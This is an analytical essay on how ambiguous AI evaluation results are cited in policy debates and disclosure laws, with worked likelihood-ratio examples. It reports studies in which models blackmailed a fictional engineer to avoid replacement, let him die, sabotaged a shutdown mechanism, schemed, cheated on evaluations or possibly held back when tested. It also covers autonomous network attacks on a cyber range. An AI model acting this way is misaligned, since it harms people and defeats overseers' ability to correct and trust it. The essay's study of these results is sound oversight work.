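# Ambiguous AI evaluation results as evidence in policy debates

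## What AI evaluations are and how they reach lawmakers

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI rely heavily on these tests because the worst harms they fear have not happened yet. Opposing sides often use the same result. In 2026, for example, two guests on an American business programme discussed an experiment in which AI models in a simulated company resorted to blackmail. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, took it as a warning about systems that overstep their permissions. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the study "irresponsible" and said its designers had worked to get the result, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*.

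### Kinds of test

For most of the history of machine learning, evaluation meant benchmarking, in which researchers run a model on a standard set of questions and score it on agreed metrics (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026). A benchmark of hard science questions is a typical capability evaluation, a test of what a system can do when it is trying to succeed.

A behaviour test measures what a system does when it has a chance to misbehave. The blackmail experiment is a famous example. In the first version, from May 2025, the AI developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which the model was told that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in most cases.

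Capability evaluations and behaviour tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. Anthropic tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, sent the results to a House committee in written answers. Clark (2025) reported in *Questions for the Record* that an updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. The same answers include Anthropic's conclusion that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. Both findings can be true, since R1 rarely refused but didn't know enough to add much danger. Quoting only one of them can make R1 seem either dangerous or harmless.

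An uplift study compares how people perform with an AI system and without it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published an early one in 2023. They had some people plan a biological attack with a chatbot's help and others plan one using only the internet, and found that the chatbot did not make the plans more viable.

All these results tend to end up in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. The Opus 4 blackmail scenario first appeared in one.

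### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the tests themselves. They have the unreleased model and the computing power. They also have a commercial interest in good results for their own models and poor results for competitors' models.

Outsiders often need the vendor's permission to test an AI product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with AI governance experts on its faculty, that nearly signed a software licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. The vendor dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations.

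Governments have built their own testing bodies. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in 2023. In 2025 the British one became the UK AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with a body of this kind. It also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI as having voluntary testing arrangements with CAISI. Anthropic's agreement dates from August 2024 and covers tests before and after a model's release. Clark told Congress that Anthropic needs the help because its national security expertise is limited compared with the federal government's.

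Independent groups also evaluate AI models. The best known is METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. It depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### How a result travels

The blackmail result reached Congress about five weeks after it appeared in a system card. Fortune covered the Opus 4 scenario on 23 May 2025. In June, Anthropic published a larger study that included other companies' models, and on 23 June Fortune ran Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Two days later, the House select committee on China held a hearing on AI.

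In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the hearing based on the video. By his account, Clark used his opening statement to bring up the blackmail findings, which came from a test about a fictional engineer. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then asked whether he should worry about AI systems using his bank information against him. Clark said no, on the grounds that Anthropic publishes this research and that there should be more of it. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer," Dunn replied. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, published for lawyers in July, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) used the study to argue that "rogue AI" was no longer just science fiction.

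Written testimony has room for more detail, but readers may not notice it. In a question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, assumed that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" the weapons requests that DeepSeek's model answers. Clark's reply reported that two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 of the 24 concerning questions. That is far better than R1's four refusals, and Stevens may have had a different set of prompts in mind, but "consistently" overstates a refusal rate of about half. Clark's reply did not correct the word and went on to recommend that Congress keep DeepSeek away from advanced chips and strengthen CAISI. Anthropic chose these figures and competes with DeepSeek, which is relevant context but doesn't make the figures wrong.

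Members of Congress also write to developers directly. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had caused real security breaches during evaluations. The office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent the company a letter asking whether the models had disabled or evaded its monitoring. A follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) quoted Anthropic's own account as evidence that its systems might never have caught the problem. CFO Dive reported that Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a sponsor of one of several federal bills on frontier AI, used the same disclosures to call for hearings.

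Some information about evaluations reaches officials privately. They get briefings, and the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which developers have discussed their risk assessments with its AI Office since 2025. Governments also commission public reports. More than a hundred experts prepared the 2026 International AI Safety Report, with the support of over 30 countries. It warns that current tests often fail to predict how a system will perform in the real world.

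### What the law makes developers disclose

Until recently, developers could choose how much to publish. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

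The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires those large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. This means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with weapons or a model escaping control. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card counts as the report. The law mostly made an existing industry practice mandatory, and developers still write the summaries themselves.

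New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then negotiated amendments (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws together a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states.

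The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet obligations that the EU's AI Act has imposed since August 2025. Most of the relevant companies have signed it. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those obligations on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

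| Rule | From when | Evaluation results to disclose | Incident reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results with each new model | Within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks, transparency reports and outside audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Within 72 hours |
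| EU code of practice | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | All relevant results to the AI Office, with methods and samples; a summary for the public where necessary | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, a signatory must give the AI Office every evaluation result that bears on a model's systemic risks, not just a summary. It must explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers used to bring out what the model can do. It must also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the result. No state law asks for anything like that. The Illinois bill comes closest. The engrossed text of its *Artificial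 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires machine-readable summaries to help people verify claims about models. But the full European report goes to the AI Office, so members of the European Parliament who want to quote a result in a debate will usually have to work from a summary, much like legislators in Sacramento.

Incident reports are a separate channel, and the state laws keep most test results out of it. All three states count it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They make an exception for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to stop running such tests. But when a model deceives its developer in one of these tests, the state normally learns of it only if the developer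 includes it in a summary. The duty to report also depends on what a test's designers meant to elicit, which people can dispute.

The three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* enforces this with penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. These rules apply only to the companies that run the tests, so senators, lobbyists and columnists can still quote the results selectively.

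### The case against relying on ambiguous results

More disclosure will put more results into circulation. Whether that helps anyone to settle a policy dispute is a different matter, and there is a fairly simple argument that often it won't:

1. Many results that people cite in AI policy debates are about as probable under one explanation as under a rival explanation that would call for a different policy.
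2. Such a result should change beliefs only a little.
3. Readers' prior views and interests then decide how they read the result and whether they cite it.
4. To settle a policy dispute, evidence must move people on both sides.
5. So ambiguous results are poor evidence for settling policy disputes.

The opening claim is empirical and can be checked only by going through the results. Some are clear enough: R1 refused 4 of 24 questions, which leaves little doubt about its willingness to answer them. The claim that beliefs should change only a little follows from probability theory, where the likelihood ratio measures how well a result tells two hypotheses apart. David Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations give some information, and that policymakers who ignore them are left with no evidence at all. He and the sceptic can both be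 right, because a result that should change beliefs only a little still gives some information.

The point about prior views is a claim about psychology. Atkins and Sacks fit it, but so would two people who had heard different accounts of the study, and we can't tell from one television programme which explanation is right.

The requirement that evidence persuade both sides is probably the easiest to attack. Legislatures decide by majority, and three states have passed nearly the same law while people still disagree about what the blackmail tests show. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that hearing testimony and an expert report pointed to capabilities that "could pose potential catastrophic risk", and they acted on that possibility. A sceptic can answer that winning a vote doesn't settle a dispute, and that a law which mostly requires disclosure doesn't need much agreement about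 the evidence. The strongest objection to the argument, though, is that weak evidence can justify action when the stakes are high.

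## What makes a result ambiguous and how much it should change anyone's mind

A result is ambiguous when two explanations fit it about equally well and each would call for a different policy. For example, a pass on a safety test is ambiguous if a dangerous model would pass about as often as a safe one. The definition includes policy because lawmakers lose little by not knowing which explanation is true if they would do the same thing either way.

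People also call results ambiguous when they are just imprecise because the testers ran too few trials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a set of 95 hacking puzzles. On the expert-level ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a gap that AISI put within the margin of error. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported both scores and that caveat, but its headline still put GPT-5.5 ahead. More trials might show which model is better, but it's hard to think of a law that should depend on the answer, since both models solve about 70% of expert-level puzzles.

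Some policy questions can be answered even when a measurement is very imprecise. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the answer depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. According to R&D World, discarding the suspect runs removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of its figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which is a reason to want a second opinion on that conclusion.

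An invalid result comes from a test that measures the wrong thing, so running more trials doesn't help. A contested result has clear data that some readers won't accept. An investor in DeepSeek might dismiss R1's low refusal rate, but this wouldn't make the figure ambiguous. A caveated result is clear within stated limits. For example, a drug trial in adults can give a clear result for adults, and the lack of data on children is a problem only for someone deciding whether to give the drug to children.

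### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the result isn't evidence for either hypothesis over the other. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

R1's 4 refusals out of 24 are an example of a clear result. Suppose R1's true refusal rate on such questions is either one in five or one in two (Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused about half). If we treat the questions as independent, a model that refuses one in five would refuse exactly 4 out of 24 about 20% of the time, while a model that refuses half would do so about 0.06% of the time. The result is therefore about 300 times as likely under the lower refusal rate.

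Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 20% probability becomes 20 to 80, or 0.25:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds before the result come from the reader's prior, which is how probable they thought the hypothesis was beforehand. A sceptic who thought there was only a 1% chance that R1 had a lower refusal rate would start with odds of about 0.01. Multiplying by 300 gives odds of about 3, or a probability of roughly 75%.

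A clean safety test often carries much less weight. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that weight for red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In one worked case, a model gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts, the number in a public test set called AdvBench. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts with the hypothesis that it does so for 0.05%. Kaur chose a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim.

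A model with a harm rate of 0.1% responds safely to any one prompt 99.9% of the time. Its chance of responding safely to all 520 prompts is 0.999^520, or about 59%. For a model with a harm rate of 0.05%, the chance is 0.9995^520, or about 77%. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77.

A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the higher harm rate starts with odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 0.19, so the probability falls to about 16%. A reader who starts at 80% ends at about 76%. Both have handled the evidence correctly, and they are still almost 60 points apart.

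But the ratio depends on which hypotheses we compare. The same clean test is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only about 0.5% of the time. So it makes little sense to call a result ambiguous without naming the hypotheses it fails to distinguish.

### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur also works backwards, from the strength of evidence someone wants to the number of prompts they need. Let p be the higher harm rate and r the fraction of it that the rival hypothesis proposes, so r is 0.5 for a halving. Let τ (tau) be the likelihood ratio that a clean result should reach, such as 0.1 for a tenfold cut in the odds. The number of prompts, n, must then satisfy

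n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation on the right shows that n grows in proportion to 1/p. If a harm is ten times rarer, testers need ten times as many prompts. The table applies this to a reader who starts out 20% sure of the higher harm rate.

| Higher harm rate (the rival is half of it) | Chance that a model with the higher rate gives 520 clean answers | Likelihood ratio | The 20% belief falls to | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold cut in the odds |
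|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 1.8% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 16% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 19.6% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | just under 20% | 460,514 |

A clean result is strong evidence about common harms, because a model that often misbehaves would almost certainly have done so during testing, but it is weak evidence about rare harms, because even a dangerous model would usually pass. The harms that lawmakers worry about most may well be rare. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts, in which case a clean benchmark result can't even halve the odds that a model is dangerous once the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't assert that help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, since nobody has good figures for the rates. If it is, bigger benchmarks won't help, and developers will need another kind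 of evidence to show that a model is safe.

One harmful answer can also be weaker evidence than it looks. In the 0.1% case, exactly one harmful answer in 520 has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which moves the 20% reader up to about 28%. In the 1% case, one harmful answer is evidence for the *safer* hypothesis, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to give about five. But if testers can reproduce a harmful answer, it shows that the model can produce it, however many clean answers the model also gives.

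Kaur rejects the conclusion, sometimes drawn by critics, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For harms that occur at a rate of around 1%, existing public test sets are big enough to support a substantial claim. The main weakness of the argument is that Kaur had to assume the harm rates, because developers publish so few real ones. The broad pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures, but anyone applying the table to a real model would need a harm rate for it.

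All of this concerns fixed lists of prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model can get far more evidence from a single attempt, if the attack works much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to match that.

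Now suppose that the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones too. Either outcome is then equally probable for both kinds of model, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the result provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. To interpret an attack's success rate, testers therefore need to know how often the attack works on models that are acceptably safe and how often it works on models they know to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build reference models of the dangerous kind but almost never publish how their tests perform on them.

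### Where ambiguity comes from

Small samples are the easiest source of ambiguity to understand. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would score exactly 3 out of 10 about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would do so about 20% of the time. The first probability is about 0.6 times the second, so the result barely distinguishes between the two rates. But one success would have been enough to show that the model can complete the attack.

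A sample can also contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153. Similarly, a hundred attempts by an expert who adjusts each one in light of the last count as one trial.

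A result is ambiguous when it's unclear whether the test measures what people say it measures. This is a question of construct validity, and bigger samples can't settle it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what exactly a claim says, what the testers actually tested, and whether the two match. Claims about abstractions such as intelligence need much more support than claims about things testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic.

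Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score about 65%. They consider three claims that a high score might support:

- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The benchmark mostly supports this.
- It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, since GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering, for instance, and has no open-ended questions.
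- It has general reasoning abilities. GPQA largely doesn't support this, because it doesn't cover varied types of reasoning and nobody has shown that its scores carry over to reasoning outside science.

They grade each claim on whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with established measures, captures the intended ability, holds up in other settings and takes account of how people will use the score. They describe the grades as subjective. A likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion about the broadest claim. A model that reasons well in general would do well on GPQA, but so would a model that has learned a lot of science and is good at multiple-choice tests, so the score is ambiguous between the two explanations. The broad claim might still be true, but supporting it would take other evidence.

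Artificial scenarios raise a similar doubt about whether a result would hold in the real world. After Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones, AISI said that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI explained that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Prompt lists have the same weakness. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that they looked quite different. This doesn't discredit the benchmarks, since they imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users, but a clean benchmark result is weak evidence about real use without a further argument linking the two.

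Other results are hard to interpret because they have no comparison group. Irregular, a company that tests models for their hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges built from real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how hard Irregular made the challenges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same 226, so the newer model is clearly much better at them. To judge whether Astra is better than a competent human hacker, we would also need a human score.

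Sometimes the testers have the information but don't publish it. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases on 328 held-out prompts. As Kaur points out, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If at least one response to each of the four prompts was bad, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, but the card doesn't include enough information to calculate it. Across nine such disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one measure that came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and total outcomes.

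A model's failure on a test is ambiguous when the model may have lacked the ability or testers may have under-elicited it by giving it too little time, weak tools or poor prompts. Some models may also hold back if they suspect a test. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hardest hacking test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompting.

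### A hard case: AISI's Zero Energy test

AISI published that test on 1 December 2026, and the definition is somewhat hard to apply to it. The result was dramatic but had many caveats, so a reader could reasonably call it either alarming or inconclusive.

The test is a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network that a model must attack on its own. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for corporate work, management and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to take control of the Windows systems in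 the research section by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password. AISI gave them only that goal. Its earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has no such route.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

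Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. That prediction makes it hard to argue that AISI built the test to produce an alarming result.

Several caveats suggest the test was easier than a real attack. The range had automated security software but no security team watching for intruders. AISI switched off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Finally, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so AISI says the models effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise".

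Sol probably had the same head start as the two Astra models, because the fault was in the range, but the wording of the published accounts leaves room for doubt. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the abstract of the technical report, states that AISI tested all three models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, but it doesn't mention the router. AISI describes the error as giving "the models" more access, whereas Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, applies it to the two Astra models.

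If Sol's range had the same router error, the error can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, because the same shortcut was open to all three. If AISI tested Sol on a correctly configured range, Sol faced a harder task and some of the gap may be due to the router. Either way, Irregular's scores of 86 and 34 point to a large jump from Sol to GPT-6 Astra on a separate set of tests. The comparison supports the claim that Sol *couldn't* have solved Zero Energy less strongly, since AISI thinks a bigger budget or better prompting might have been enough.

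The caveats barely weaken the narrowest conclusion, that the Astra models can work out a new attack on a hardened but unwatched network and carry it out without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which a model that succeeded only half the time would do in about one of every 4,000 sets of 12. With 95% confidence, its true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are good evidence about Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about hardened networks in general. Kaur's warning about counting trials applies here too.

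The setup error most weakens claims about breaking in from outside. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk framework, and AISI says the results support the rating. One of the criteria, as Thesis9 describes it, is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Calling an attack that skipped the outer machines "end-to-end" is a stretch. A defender of the rating could reply that real intruders often get in another way, such as with a stolen password, and that these models had no passwords. AISI plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it, which should help settle this.

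The result is ambiguous about whether the models could evade a security team, because nobody was watching the network. A stealthy model and a clumsy one would both have succeeded, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could get past a capable security team.

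Other caveats suggest the test may have understated the danger. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and says that better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve on them. Haigh adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The test is already enough for a firm deciding whether to patch its systems faster, since the advice would be much the same whether or not the models can evade a good security team.

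The safeguards were disabled, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version in November, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards. This limitation is serious for a rule about how OpenAI sells access, but matters much less for a rule about models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from those. Haigh expects open models with comparable hacking ability to appear during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months.

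## The blackmail tests: one alarming result, two explanations

In Anthropic's blackmail tests, models threatened a man at a fictional company, often in a large majority of runs, and Anthropic published the rates. Nobody seriously disputes these results, but people disagree about why the models did it. The models could be willing to hurt people to protect themselves or their goals, or they could have been following the cues of a story with one obvious next move.

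### What Anthropic tested

In the May 2025 version, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant with access to company emails, from which it learned about its replacement and the engineer's affair. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) included an instruction to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, which matters for interpreting the result.

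In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that its replacement didn't share its values. But even when the emails stated that the replacement had the same values and was more capable, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail, but less often.

The designers left Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, because it strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes extreme actions like this as "rare and difficult to elicit". That description and the 84% rate can both be right, since the rate comes from one scenario built to produce blackmail and "rare" covers all the other situations that the testers tried. A lobbyist could quote either one accurately and leave a false impression.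 Overall, Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was about as likely to misbehave as its predecessors and that the findings didn't amount to a major new risk.

The card also reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 at all because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic replied that the early version had been far too ready to obey harmful system prompts, and that this "largely but not entirely" explained Apollo's findings. So the argument over whether the model was scheming or just following hints in its instructions began before the public had seen it.

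In June 2025 Anthropic followed up with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The model now played an AI named Alex, which an executive named Kyle planned to replace. Nolan reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, Kyle's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Most of the models were willing to let him die when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and his plans.

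The researchers were fairly open about the tests' limits. They wrote that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that a model in real use would usually have other options. They called the version with the emergency alert "extremely contrived".

They also prompted Opus 4 to consider, before it acted, whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. This makes it hard to argue that the model saw through the fiction and blackmailed Kyle as a kind of game. But the model sorted the runs itself, and it may have convinced itself that the story was real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail. The gap therefore doesn't prove that believing in the threat causes the blackmail.

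### Why a high rate settles so little

The goal explanation is that the model pursues its assigned goal, or its own survival, at other people's expense. The story explanation is that the model has learned from human writing how stories tend to go, so when it is given an affair, a deadline and a hint about its long-term goals, it continues the story with blackmail.

The two explanations call for different policies. A lawmaker who believes the goal explanation has reason to slow down releases and look hard for hidden plans, because a model with that disposition might act on it anywhere. One who believes the story explanation has more reason to regulate how companies set up AI agents, including what the agents can access and what instructions they get. The ambiguity matters much less to a company deciding whether to let an agent read everyone's email, because either explanation is a reason to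 be careful.

The blackmail rate only weakly separates the two explanations, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model would blackmail in 90% of runs if the goal explanation were right, and in 85% if the other were. The likelihood ratio for a blackmail threat is then 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. A reader who gave the goal explanation a 20% chance of being right should raise that to about 21% after seeing a blackmail threat.

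Running the test a thousand times would multiply the small likelihood ratios into strong evidence only if the explanations predicted blackmail rates of 90% and 85%. Nobody can derive figures that precise from either explanation, because each is compatible with a wide range of high rates. The tests did refute the idea that a commercial chatbot trained to be helpful and honest wouldn't blackmail anyone, which plenty of people probably believed before May 2025.

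Researchers can better distinguish the two explanations by changing the scenario in a way that should affect the model's behavior under only one of them. Anthropic's variations do this to a limited extent. If Opus 4 had cared only about its goal, it should have welcomed a more capable successor with the same values, so the 84% blackmail rate in that scenario is some evidence against that version of the goal explanation. It isn't evidence against a desire to survive or against the story explanation.

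### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler experiment at around the same time. A model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep going. It sometimes did so even after Palisade had warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply.

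Google DeepMind's interpretability team then rebuilt the test and changed the instructions one step at a time, testing mainly Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported the results in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown by immediately requesting the next problem. A run in which the model tried to submit its answers early counted as a failure, so the 7% compliance rate in the table doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged anything in the other 93% of runs.

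| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice partway through the maths task | 7% |
| The same, after a warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, after a clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same clear statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it and its own machine will be wiped | 100% |
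| A shutdown request that arrives only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The priority statement also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. This is strong evidence about these three models in this setting. If Gemini had even a 1% chance of resisting in each run under the clear instructions, the probability of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would have been about 0.004%.

The last row is a control, in which the shutdown came after the models had finished their work. A model that valued its survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist then as before, but none of the three resisted. This result is weaker evidence against the worry that models will do harm to complete a task, because the task was already over.

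DeepMind also read Gemini's written reasoning and found that, in 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. In the comments under the post, one reader objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, since someone told to take a maths quiz, and to hand over their pen if anybody asks for it, doesn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that getting the key anyway is the puzzle.

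DeepMind concluded that the test is much stronger evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of models having plans of their own. It did not rule out that models have a mild preference for survival that the test is too noisy to detect.

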